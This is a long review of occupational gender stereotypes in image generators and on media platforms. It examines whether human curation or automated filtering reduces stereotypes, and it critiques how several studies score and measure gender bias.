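# Human curation, automated filtering and occupational gender stereotypes in image models

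## What is being compared and how stereotypes are counted

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Most of these models return a man far more often than a woman for the prompt "engineer", and most return a woman for "nurse". Pictures like these, in which the worker has the gender people expect for the job, follow an occupational gender stereotype. Researchers usually measure such stereotypes by the share of women among the people a model shows for each occupation.

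A generator learns such associations largely from its training images, and people or software select among images before its release. The question is whether the stereotype shrinks more when people do the selecting than when software does. In earlier research on media platforms, human-curated sites challenged occupational stereotypes more than an algorithm-led one did. A generator is more complicated than a website because its makers select images several times, in different ways and for different reasons.

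### From web pages to a finished generator

The raw material is a web scrape, in which software visits pages and copies their images and the text attached to them. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) reports that the first version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's family of openly released image generators, trained on 2.3 billion images. The organisation LAION had assembled them from Common Crawl, which scrapes billions of web pages every month. Nobody looks through the images one by one at this stage, but people have still shaped the collection by taking the photographs, publishing them and writing the words beside them.

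Much of a scrape is junk (logos, broken files, captions unrelated to the picture), so developers filter it. In automated filtering, software scores every item and keeps those on one side of a threshold. The best-known scorer is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, all of the same length. OpenAI trained it on a very large set of captioned web images to produce similar lists for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for a picture and some other caption. The similarity of the two lists can then serve as a score for how well any image matches any text, and a filter can drop every pair that scores below a threshold. Developers have also built other scorers on top of CLIP, such as ones that rate how attractive an image is.

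None of this explicitly involves gender, but CLIP's score for "a photo of an engineer" depends on which pictures people on the web have captioned that way, so a picture of a woman engineer may score differently from an otherwise similar picture of a man.

The generator then trains on whatever remains. Most systems in this literature are diffusion models. Developers add noise to the training images and train a network to remove it, guided by the captions. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. Some developers then train the network briefly on a small set of high-quality images. Meta's generator Emu first trained on 1.1 billion image–text pairs and then on only a few thousand high-quality images that Meta had carefully selected, according to Hammad and Sowah.

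Preference labelling usually comes after that. People see two images for the same prompt and pick the better one, and each choice is a preference label. Developers can use many of these labels to train a reward model, which gives any image a quality score. In the last stage, tuning, they adjust the generator so that its images score higher, or tune it directly on the preference labels.

Commercial products may also rewrite prompts, which makes it hard to trace a stereotype back to the data. When Hammad and Sowah sent prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the service revised every one before generating an image. It turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. Although this rewriting selects no images, it can completely change the share of women in the results.

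### Human and automated selection

Human curation means that people decide item by item what to keep, how to label it or which of two images is better. In practice it mixes with automated filtering, because many filters learn from human labels and people often choose only among images that software has already filtered. Reward models also combine the two, since they learn from human choices and then score images automatically.

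The contrast between "human" and "automated" conflates who judges an image, what the judge has to decide, and whether anyone was aiming for gender balance. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) describes a website its authors built that separates some of these factors. Visitors see pictures of the same occupation from two generators and vote on bias, image quality and fit to the prompt. The judge and the pictures stay the same across all three votes, but the same generator need not win each one, since choosing the sharper picture of an engineer doesn't express a view on whether the engineer should be a woman.

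The goal can also vary independently of the judge. A program can follow a written rule such as "prefer the image of a woman", and the resulting constructed preference labels don't depend on anyone's taste. If a generator tuned on those labels shows more women engineers than one tuned on ordinary human votes, the difference is probably due to the rule rather than to the automated judge. A clean test would change only the judge and keep the task and goal the same.

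### Two baselines

Under the parity baseline, images of each occupation should show half women and half men. Under the labour-statistics baseline, the share of women in the images should match their share of the occupation's real workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses both baselines. For parity, it reports the distance between the share of men in the images and 50%. For labour statistics, it reports the share of women in the images minus their share of the workforce.

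Take an occupation in which 20% of workers are women.

| Women in the images | Against parity (50%) | Against the workforce (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points too few | 10 points too few |
| 20% | 30 points too few | match |
| 50% | match | 30 points too many |

A generator that moves from 10% to 20% has improved by either standard. If it then moves from 20% to 50%, it has improved relative to parity but got worse relative to the workforce, so a claim that some method "reduced bias" means little until one knows the baseline. Real cases can be more extreme. Hammad and Sowah found that 73% of DALL-E 3's pilots were women, against 5.8% of pilots in a survey they cite, which puts the generator 23 points from parity and 67 from the workforce. They don't say which standard a generator ought to meet. Statistics can't settle that, because it depends on whether a picture of a pilot should describe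 the profession as it is or present it as open to everyone.

The labour-statistics baseline also depends on how occupations are grouped and which country the figures come from. Gupta and Brown needed a figure for "cleaner", but US statistics separate janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) from maids and housekeepers (about 89%), so they used a weighted average of 46%. Their 48% figure for "scientist" covers both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). Audits have used American, German and Finnish figures.

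Gupta and Brown use "amplification gap" to mean the difference between the gender split in generated images and the split in the workforce. In the stricter sense, bias amplification means that a model's output has a larger gender skew than its training data. A generator that exactly matched the gender split of its training images would amplify nothing in this sense, but its output could still have a far smaller share of women than the workforce if the training images showed too few women.

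### Deciding who counts as a woman

Audits of this kind cover thousands or millions of images, so software usually assigns the gender. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), one program finds the people in an image and crops each of them out. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then labels each crop as female, male or unclear. Cropping removes background, such as a building site, that may lead the model to label a person male, in which case the audit would attribute the labelling model's stereotype to the image generator. The team discarded images with no person, with no identifiable gender, or with both a man and a woman. They dropped a prompt if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remained. The share of women for a prompt is F / (F + M), where F and M are the numbers of remaining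 images that show women and men.

Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, face-analysis software that outputs "Man" or "Woman", and set it to return a label even when it found no clear face. One of them checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the software on 48. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) covers only about 500 images, few enough to use human annotators instead. At least two annotators looked at each image, and their agreement on gender, corrected for chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

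All these methods record perceived gender, which can conflict with the identity of a real person in a photograph, but a generated person has no gender identity. Dong and Wang (2026) build on this point in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. They argue that predicting gender always restricts people's freedom to determine their own to some degree, and that sorting generated faces still reinforces the idea that everyone is visibly a man or a woman. Yet the labels can validly measure how often a generator shows people who look like women, if researchers draw conclusions about groups of images and not about single ones. Such a count captures almost none of the discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people.

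Labellers can also rely on the wrong cues. Dong and Wang cite research in which background colours helped predict gender even after the researchers removed the person from the picture. They recommend adding up a labeller's raw scores instead of forced yes-or-no labels, which can distort a group's total.

### What recent audits found

In September 2026, Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium) on 20 occupations. They generated 100 images for each job and model, using five neutral wordings with 20 images each, for a total of 8,000. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of them as men. Compared with US workforce data, the four models underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points across all the jobs, and by 26 to 46 points across the ten that women have historically dominated. (The paper's headline range of 20 to 46 points combines these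 two sets of averages.) Women hold 48% of US science jobs but made up between 1% and 18% of the generated scientists. Newer versions did not improve steadily. The average shortfall across all the jobs grew from 27 points in version 1.5 to 31 in XL, then fell to 20 in 3 Medium, but 3 Medium showed 98% of pilots as men, more than any earlier version.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the overall figure. Agreement on 48 of 50 images is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 86%. Even at that rate, if every error had labelled a woman as a man, more than 60% of the images would still show men.

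The results for individual jobs are less reliable. DeepFace classified the people in 57.6% of the images for the ten historically female occupations as men, including 71–80% of social workers in the three older models. Male social workers go against the stereotype, so if these labels are right, the models have a general default to men in addition to whatever they associate with each job. Other audits don't show the same reversal. Gupta and Brown report that 60% of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses were women, while Hammad and Sowah counted 50 women out of 50. Most of Gupta and Brown's XL teachers were men, while human annotators in the study by Raza and colleagues saw only women among ten teachers from XL Turbo, a faster variant. Different prompts may explain some of this, but a classifier that mislabels some women as men would produce the same pattern, and a hand check of 50 images includes only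 two or three per occupation, too few to catch the error. The male majority among teachers is therefore uncertain, though the shortage of women among engineers and scientists looks solid.

The audit by Girrbach and colleagues is much larger, and its results are closer to the textbook stereotype. They ran five open image generators on 575 occupations from US statistics, and for most occupations the models produced only images of men. Women made up about 1% of the people in images of construction jobs and about 96% in images of nursing jobs. The models often exaggerated the real imbalance, both in jobs held mostly by men and in jobs held mostly by women.

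Klassert and colleagues came to a different conclusion in June 2026. They tested five generators on 151 occupations, in English and German, and found no exaggeration relative to German labour statistics. In technical and engineering work, four of the five showed a smaller male majority than the real one. This suggests the American comparison may not hold everywhere, but I would not put too much weight on it. The study used statistics for broad sectors that matched the job list only roughly, and a sector average can look realistic even when the images for each job show nearly all men or nearly all women.

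Commercial systems are harder to characterize. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (October 2026) reported that Midjourney, given neutral prompts, depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, including nurse and dental hygienist. Raza and colleagues generated ten images per job with each of five models. Four of the models, including Google's Imagen 4, showed no women as software engineers, and four showed only women as nurses. DALL-E 3 was the exception in both cases, but audits of it disagree. Hammad and Sowah found more women than men in 28 of 30 professions, while Klassert and colleagues found an even split overall. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used Finnish statistics, women made up 3.2% of the people DALL-E 3 showed in gender-balanced occupations. Hidden prompt rewriting is a plausible cause of these differences, since OpenAI can change it at any time without changing the model.

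Changing only the wording of a prompt can reverse the gender balance of the images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested two commercial generators in January 2026 with prompts that named no occupation. Women appeared in 93.7% of images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 29.4% of images from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. With the OpenAI model, "a human being" produced women in 0.8% of images and "someone" in 72.5%. An audit that uses only one wording per job may therefore be measuring the effect of that wording.

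### How women and men appear

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, November 2026) examined differences in how men and women are portrayed, which counting them misses. Its prompts named the gender, requesting a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations from four generators. Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the gender word differed. A vision-language model then described posture, gaze, clothing and objects without mentioning gender.

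A model could show exactly 50% women engineers and still have all of the following differences in how it portrays women and men. In all four generators, men were more often shown working, looking down at the task with the tools of the job in hand, while women more often posed or stood idle. This gap in activity appeared when the prompt named an occupation but not in plain portraits. In three of the generators, the difference in posture and activity was clearly larger for jobs in which women are rare. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator.

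Chakraborty and colleagues reduced the gap without changing any training data. The layout of an image largely settles in the first 10–20% of the noise-removal steps, so they had the generator follow the average of its "man" and "woman" predictions early on and the prediction for the requested gender afterwards. This cut their main measure of the difference in posture, activity and objects by 79–97%, and the age gap by 29–40%.

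## Media platforms: editors and contributors against algorithms

The claim that human curation weakens occupational stereotypes rests largely on one comparison of photographs on media platforms. In *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?*, Singh, Chayko and colleagues (2019; journal publication 2020) searched for pictures of workers on four websites. Three rely heavily on people to choose content, and one relies mostly on an algorithm. They concluded that stereotypes weaken most where people create and choose the content directly. The study did not involve image generators, but web scrapes collect the kind of photographs it examined.

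### Four jobs on four websites

The Rutgers University team chose two occupations that women dominate in the United States (librarian and nurse) and two that men dominate (computer programmer and civil engineer). They looked for pictures of each on Twitter, Wikipedia, the New York Times website and Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs.

Singh and colleagues treated human and automated selection as a continuum. They placed Twitter towards the automated end because its software orders an enormous number of posts with little human moderation. They placed Wikipedia, the New York Times and Shutterstock towards the human end because volunteers check Wikipedia's articles and professional staff "presumably" vet what the other two publish. They did not measure how much of the selection people did on any of the four platforms.

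Two of the sites had no search function for images alone, so the team sent every query through Bing. The query "Librarian site:twitter.com", for example, returns images from Twitter only. The team requested portrait photographs and downloaded up to 100 for each job and site. As a baseline, they also ran each search without naming a site. Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, then labelled the person nearest the centre of each picture as a man or a woman, and the team kept only labels with a confidence score above 90. They repeated the whole process in the summers of 2018 and 2019. The table gives the percentage of women, averaged over the two years.

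| | US workforce | Twitter | New York Times | Wikipedia | Shutterstock | Bing, no site named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 79.0 | 69.5 | 45.5 | 24.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Nurse | 89.3 | 83.0 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Computer programmer | 21.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 9.5 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Civil engineer | 14.6 | 14.5 | 39.1 | 2.5 | 27.0 | 14.5 |

To estimate the error in this process, the team also searched each site for "woman" and "man", which should return 100% and 0% women. The results were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, though by 9 points for "woman" on Wikipedia. The low average error is reassuring for easy pictures, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy for pictures such as an engineer in a helmet, whose gender is harder for software to judge.

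### What the stereotype score measures

Singh and colleagues scored each site by comparing the share of women in its pictures of four jobs with the share in labour statistics. For each job, a site gains a point for every percentage point its share differs from the workforce share in the direction of 50%, and loses a point for every percentage point away from it. Women make up 89.3% of nurses but 57.5% of the nurses in the New York Times pictures, so the newspaper gains 31.8 points for nurses. It loses 6.3 points for programmers because the share of women in its pictures was even lower than in the workforce. The final score is the average over the four jobs.

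The New York Times scored 20.9, Wikipedia 12.2, Shutterstock 5.2 and Twitter 1.9. Twitter's last place is the main evidence for human curation. Against the labour-statistics baseline alone, Twitter would have come first, because its pictures missed the workforce figure by an average of 6 points, compared with 10 for Shutterstock and 24 for both the New York Times and Wikipedia. The paper notes this reversal and describes the automated site as replicating society and the human-curated sites as more likely to challenge it.

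Wikipedia's second place is odd, though, because its pictures showed fewer women than the workforce in all four jobs, and almost no women engineers. Most of its score comes from librarians, where women made up 79% of the workforce but 24.5% of the people pictured. This difference adds 54.5 points to Wikipedia's score, even though the pictures are nearly as far from 50% as the workforce is, in the opposite direction.

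A little algebra shows what went wrong. Let F be the average share of women that a site shows for librarians and nurses, and M its average for programmers and engineers. In the workforce, F − M is 66.25 points. The published score then reduces to

score = (66.25 − (F − M)) / 2

The score depends only on how much the share of women differs between the two kinds of job. A site would score 33.1, well above the New York Times, whether it showed half women in every job or only men in every job. The formula does measure how strongly a worker's gender depends on the job, but it can't detect a shortage of women across all occupations.

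The next table splits the score by type of job, which makes the problem visible. It also gives each site's average distance from 50% women, a more direct measure of parity. Unlike the original paper, it includes scores for the Bing searches that named no site.

| | Published score | Librarian and nurse | Programmer and engineer | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 20.9 | +33 | +9 | 14.5 |
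| Wikipedia | 12.2 | +36 | −12 | 33.6 |
| Shutterstock | 5.2 | −2 | +13 | 27.9 |
| Twitter | 1.9 | +8 | −4 | 31.3 |
| Bing, no site named | (4.8) | 0 | +9 | 28.4 |
| US workforce | (0) | 0 | 0 | 33.1 |

Wikipedia drops from second place to last when sites are ranked by distance from parity, and its pictures are slightly further from an even gender split than the workforce itself. In the male-dominated jobs, the best and worst scores both belong to human-curated sites, Shutterstock (+13) and Wikipedia (−12). The plain Bing search, an automated ranking of pages from the whole web, did as well in those jobs as the New York Times, but Bing's gain came from programmers and the newspaper's from civil engineers.

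The gap between Shutterstock and Twitter is also not robust. In 2019 alone, Shutterstock scored 5.0, Twitter 4.3, and Bing without a named site 5.3. The main part of the original ranking that held in both years is the New York Times's first place, although its score fell from 24.9 to 16.8.

Even that lead is less certain for engineers than for nurses. The newspaper's share of women among civil engineers was 47.6% in 2018 and 30.6% in 2019, and neither figure can come from exactly 100 images. The 2018 figure could come from 10 women in 21 images, or 20 in 42. If the samples were that small, the fall between the two years could easily be due to chance. The percentages for librarians and nurses are whole numbers in both years, as expected from a full set of 100.

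### Other explanations for the ranking

Even if the New York Times pictures are less stereotyped, the comparison doesn't show that editors made them so. Twitter is the only site at the automated end, and it differs from the other three in far more than how pictures are selected. Twitter's users post whatever they like, while newspaper photographers mostly take pictures of people in the news, Shutterstock's contributors upload what customers might buy, and Wikipedia's volunteers illustrate encyclopedia articles. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 85% of Wikipedia's contributors are men, whereas men and women seem to use Twitter in roughly equal numbers. Any of these differences could change who appears in a picture of a nurse.

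Twitter is also a poor stand-in for an automated filter. The paper describes it as sorting largely by recency, without any major filtering. Sorting by recency doesn't depend on whether a picture is sharp, attractive or a good match for its text, so the results closely follow what users post. If most engineers in Twitter's image results are men, that may reflect the absence of selection more than the effect of an algorithm.

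Bing chose the top 100 pictures on every site, so the "human-curated" pictures had also passed through an automated ranking and may not resemble what a reader of the newspaper would see. The authors acknowledge that they had no control over how Bing or the sites produced the results. They write that a discrepancy for the New York Times could come from how the content was created or curated, from Bing's processing or from Clarifai's labels. They therefore avoid interpreting individual figures and rely on comparisons between sites, for which the procedure was the same.

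The same procedure can still produce different errors on different platforms. Stock photographs come with keywords, so a search for "nurse" on Shutterstock will mostly find pictures that someone has tagged as nurses. A news article may mention a nurse once and carry a portrait of a politician. If Bing returned many such portraits, the New York Times results for every job would move closer to the general mix of people in the newspaper, F − M would shrink, and the score would rise even if no editor had chosen a counter-stereotypical picture. Singh and colleagues don't describe checking whether the people in the pictures did the job.

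Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) checked Google's image results for 239 job titles, and only 106 titles returned mostly pictures of the relevant worker. Searches for "physical therapist", for example, mainly returned patients. Irrelevant pictures could also explain part of the unusually even gender split among librarians and nurses in the New York Times results, but not everything about those results, since the programmers shown were overwhelmingly men.

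The study raises the possibility that editors with a common "voice" choose pictures more carefully and that some have become more aware of gender bias, but it included no interviews with editors. Singh was more confident in a Rutgers press release by Megan Schumann, saying that more direct curation "will help counter gender stereotypes". The release names the New York Times and Shutterstock as examples of such curation but omits Wikipedia, even though it had the second-highest score.

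Singh and colleagues also discuss the limits of two-gender labels at length, since both Clarifai and the US labour statistics exclude nonbinary people.

### What image search engines return

No one appears to have repeated the four-site comparison directly. Several larger studies have examined image search, where software ranks pictures that people have made and published. They show how far the gender balance in an automated ranking differs from that of the workforce, but they don't compare human with automated selection.

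In the earliest of these studies, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for 96 occupations in July 2013 and had three online workers label each picture. They kept 45 occupations after dropping those with unclear or irrelevant results. The share of women in the images was close to their share in the workforce, with two modest distortions. Women were slightly underrepresented overall, so a job with 50% women would show about 45% in the images (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). The results also seemed to exaggerate each job's existing majority, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). The two distortions add up in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones.

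Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 2020 workforce data in *An Image of Society* and found little improvement since the earlier study. For a field with 50% women, women made up 42% of the search results.

Pew's findings partly contradict the earlier result. Pew analysed more than 10,000 Google images for 105 jobs in the summer of 2018. Women made up 40% of the people in the pictures and 46% of the people in the jobs, which fits the earlier result. But the pictures were often less segregated by gender than the workforce. One gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, but made up at least 80% of the people pictured in only 21% of the searches. Women were 2% of plumbers but 9% of those pictured, and 6% of truck drivers but 15% of those pictured.

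An automated ranking would earn credit for results like these under the scoring rule that Singh and colleagues used. But the effect may be partly an artefact of the software Pew used to label gender, which agreed with human coders 88% of the time on a sample of the actual search images. If it mislabelled men and women equally often, a set of pictures with 2% women would appear to have more than 13%. Such errors move extreme results towards 50%, and could account for most or all of the extra women plumbers. The study by Kay and colleagues is more trustworthy on this point because it used human labels.

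Search companies can also change their rankings on purpose. Pew found that women appeared in 10% of the results for chief executives but held 28% of those jobs. Google later claimed to have fixed the underrepresentation of women in such searches. The University of Washington reports that its researchers found that results for "CEO" had come to match the workforce, but "CEO United States" returned fewer women. Companies can therefore move automated results towards a chosen baseline, at least for the specific searches they correct.

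### What people choose when they pick one image

Kay and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on human curation than the website comparisons do. They showed each participant eight pictures for an occupation and asked which one would best illustrate that job in a business presentation. They varied the number of men and women in the sets and included the reverse of every mix, so that chance alone would favour neither gender.

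Participants tended to choose a picture of the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation. This preference remained after Kay and colleagues accounted for separately collected ratings of how professional, competent, attractive or strange each person looked. Their fitted model implies that, in a job where nine in ten workers belong to one gender, a picture of that gender had very roughly twice the odds of being chosen. Participants also rated a set of results as higher quality when its gender mix matched the stereotype. Male and female participants did not differ noticeably in their choices or quality ratings.

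This counts against the idea that human choice in itself weakens stereotypes. People chose the pictures one at a time, from a pool with plenty of alternatives, and they leaned towards the expected gender. The task gave them no reason to do otherwise, because they were looking for a recognisable picture of a nurse or an engineer, and a familiar one works well. A photo editor told to vary the people on the page would be choosing for a different purpose.

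Raters judged pictures of a job's majority gender to be slightly more professional and less inappropriate. They may have been biased, but some pictures of the minority gender were also worse. Many of the women construction workers in the search results were sexualised models in hard hats who almost certainly did not work in construction. Someone selecting for realism and quality would have good reason to discard those pictures, but doing so would reduce the share of women.

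### Wikipedia and stock photographs

*Online images amplify gender bias*, a much larger study that Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, compared pictures with text. The researchers collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, including occupations and general roles such as "neighbour". Human coders labelled the faces. For text, the team used a model trained on Google News articles that represents each word as a list of numbers, and measured whether a category's numbers were closer to those for words such as "woman" and "she" or "man" and "he".

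Gender associations were stronger in the pictures than in the text, both for categories that lean female and for those that lean male. For the 685 occupations that the researchers could match to US labour statistics, the average share of women was about 46% in the workforce and 42.5% in the Google images. The news text was neutral on average. Selection matters more for images than for text because a photograph of a doctor almost always suggests a gender, which a sentence about a doctor can leave out.

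The team found the same general pattern in images from Wikipedia, where people select the images, and from the film database IMDb. Guilbeault told The Fuller Project, a news organisation that reports on women, that males appear in about 64% of the Google images and more than 70% of the Wikipedia images. The two collections cover different categories, so the gap is only suggestive, but it counts against a simple version of the human-curation claim and agrees with the Wikipedia figures in the Rutgers study.

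German Wikipedia allows a cleaner check because images can be collected directly from its articles, without a search engine ranking them. In *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)*, Zagovora, Flöck and Wagner (2017) collected 906 images from 345 articles about professions and had at least three people label each one. Men were the only or main people in 44.8% of the images and women in 12.4%. Most of the rest showed nobody. For professions with a male majority in the German workforce, 47.4% of images showed men and 8.4% showed women. For professions with a female majority, men still appeared more often than women, in 38.4% of images compared with 20.4%.

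Among the images with a clear gender, women made up about 15% of the people in male-majority professions and 35% in female-majority ones. Women's share varied with the type of profession, but men were the majority in both groups. Wikipedia's results in the Rutgers study showed the same pattern. Since it also appeared here without Bing or Clarifai, neither tool is likely to have created it. The result also confirms that Wikipedia's high stereotype score came from a general shortage of women. Volunteers had chosen these images individually, with no shared aim of balancing them. Singh and colleagues note that oversight on Wikipedia concentrates on accuracy and sourcing.

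The gender labels may also err in the other direction, by undercounting women. In Guilbeault and colleagues' data, women appeared even scarcer when software rather than people labelled the Google faces. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study by Otterbacher, Bates and Clough that used the same two tools as the Rutgers team and found more men than women in Bing's results for "person". Neither finding proves that Clarifai undercounted women in the occupational pictures, but a small shortage of women in software-labelled data is weak evidence of a real shortage.

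Deliberate curation is easiest to identify in stock photography. In 2014 Getty Images, a large picture agency, announced a partnership with LeanIn.org, founded by the technology executive Sheryl Sandberg, to offer more varied and less clichéd pictures of working women. Hyperallergic's *Online Images Reinforce Gender Biases Around Professions, Study Says* mentions the photographs Getty added of women in male-dominated fields as an example of what the Rutgers researchers recommend. The people involved had a stated goal and could commission new pictures to meet it. Neither account measures how much the whole collection changed.

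Shutterstock's figures are compatible with an effort of this kind. Women made up 34% of its programmers and 27% of its civil engineers, well above their share of either workforce, but also 98.5% of its nurses. A company trying to break stereotypes in general would presumably have added some male nurses, so a simpler explanation is that customers buy more pictures of women. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute part of the bias in online images to what people choose to post on blogs, the news they prefer to read and the images they buy. An algorithm that ranks popular pictures highly will reflect these human choices.

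### From websites to training data

The platform evidence supports only the narrower claim that some editors may select less stereotyped pictures, while other people who select pictures do not. This would apply to image generators only if the people who choose training images resembled those editors and had a reason, from their instructions or their own judgement, to prefer a picture of a woman engineer over an equally good picture of a man. Annotators who look only for sharp images and accurate captions have a task closer to the one in Kay and colleagues' study, where people favoured the expected gender.

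The software would have to be comparable as well. Twitter's results were ordered by date, so they reveal little about whether a CLIP filter would discard more pictures of female engineers than of male ones, or fewer. A fair test would give the filter and the people the same pool of images, have each keep the same number, and compare the share of women in each occupation before and after. None of the platform studies could do this, because each website started with its own pool.

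A newspaper editor chooses a few pictures for each article, but an image generator may train on billions. Human selection can substantially affect the generator's output only if people review a large share of those pictures, software extends their decisions to the rest, or developers give a small hand-picked set unusual influence, for example by training on it last.

The captions must also connect the picture to the job. Bing can find a newspaper photograph of a female civil engineer because the surrounding article contains the words "civil engineer". A scrape usually keeps only the short text attached to the image, which may give only her name and the location of a bridge. A generator trained on that pair would learn little about who engineers are, even if an editor had chosen the photograph carefully.

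Finally, a generator trained on the selected images may not reproduce their gender mix. The share of women among civil engineers was about 12 percentage points higher in Shutterstock's pictures than in the workforce. If a model exaggerates the majority in its training data, a gain of that size could shrink or vanish in the images it generates for the prompt "civil engineer".

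## How the gender mix of training images reaches generated images

Adding pictures of women engineers to a training set can weaken a stereotype only if the generator's output follows the gender mix in its training data. Stable Diffusion's output seems to follow it poorly. Women made up 15% of the CEOs in a sample of its training images, but less than 5% of the CEOs it generated for three of four prompts. Much of this gap comes from how people write captions, so captions affect which training images a curator would need to change.

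### Comparing training images with generated ones

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) compared the gender mix of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with that of the English part of LAION for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they randomly sampled 500 training images whose captions contained the occupation's name and generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a CEO". They used CLIP to label gender by scoring whether each picture better fitted "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man", and kept only pictures with a single face and a confident label. On 200 images that seven people also labelled, CLIP's label matched the majority's 98% of the time.

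The table gives the percentage of women for some of the occupations in version 1.4.

| | Training images | "face of" | "portrait photo" | "smiling" | "at work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 15.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| Programmer | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Mechanic | 17.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 35.3 |
| Manager | 13.0 | 20.6 | 7.8 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| Surgeon | 30.2 | 82.5 | 15.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
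| Nurse | 88.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

To measure bias amplification, Seshadri and colleagues compared how far the generated and training images were from parity. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For the portrait prompt, CEOs score 48.2 − 35.0 = 13.2 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

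This average excludes occupations whose majority gender changed between training and output, such as surgeons with the "face of" prompt. That prompt reversed the majority in 14 of the 62 occupations, so the average leaves out many of the jobs where the training images predicted the output worst.

### Why captions that state a gender distort the comparison

The paradox in the paper's title is that a generator can exaggerate the gender mix of its training data, even though it learns by fitting that data and so should reproduce the mix. Part of the explanation is that the test prompts never mention gender, while 59.5% of the sampled training captions do, through words such as "female", pronouns or first names.

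This matters because people tend to state gender in captions when it is unexpected. Seshadri and colleagues found gender information in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics.

If 176 of 1,000 training pictures of mechanics show women, then at those rates about 56 of the women and 577 of the men have captions that leave gender out. Women are therefore 17.6% of all the mechanics but only about 9% of those whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender. The other pictures of women mostly train the generator on "female mechanic", which probably has less effect on what it produces for "mechanic".

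In the 2023 preprint of the study, Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the problem with engineers. Women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions stated a gender, 10% in those whose captions did not, and 25% overall. The generator showed 10% women, which exactly matches the images with no gender in the caption but looks like strong amplification when compared with the overall 25%. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey from April 2026, still uses the uncorrected comparison, giving the 25% and 10% as an example of amplification.

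The engineer example is also unusually favourable to the caption explanation. In the full results, only one of the eight combinations of model version and prompt produced about 10% women engineers, the same share as in training images with gender-free captions. The other seven produced between 0% and 2.6%, so most of the evidence for engineers still points to amplification after the correction.

Captions and prompts can also differ in subject. Training captions containing "president" included the heads of companies and sports bodies, whereas the generator mostly produced images of national leaders, often American ones. To correct for this, the team used a separate language model to turn every caption and prompt into a list of numbers, then selected the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The next table shows how the average amplification in version 1.4 fell as the comparison became fairer.

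| Training captions used for the comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar and without a stated gender | 4.35 |

About a third of the apparent amplification remained after both corrections. That amount depended heavily on wording, from 1.1 points for "face of" to 8.7 for "portrait photo". These figures are averages of positive and negative scores, so even one near zero doesn't mean that the output matches the data in each occupation.

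Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. It was this low partly because most captions stated a gender, and the generated images matched it 98% of the time. The captions without a stated gender are a better test, and for those amplification was 2.05 points. It rose only to 2.49 when the team paraphrased the captions, so the generator had not simply memorised them.

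Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, made a similar comparison with 1.83 million LAION images and about 150 occupations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 amplified the gender bias in 56% of the occupations, reproduced it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. The researchers found it hard to trace the differences to any one component, since Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP to interpret prompts. OpenAI trained CLIP on a separate, unreleased collection. In the researchers' tests, CLIP associated men more with engineering and women more with caregiving. Curating only the generator's own training images would not change those associations.

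### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in almost all of an earlier LAION collection of about 400 million captioned images, rather than in a sample of 500 pictures per occupation. They used an object detector to draw a box around each person and discarded boxes too small for anyone to judge gender reliably. That left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

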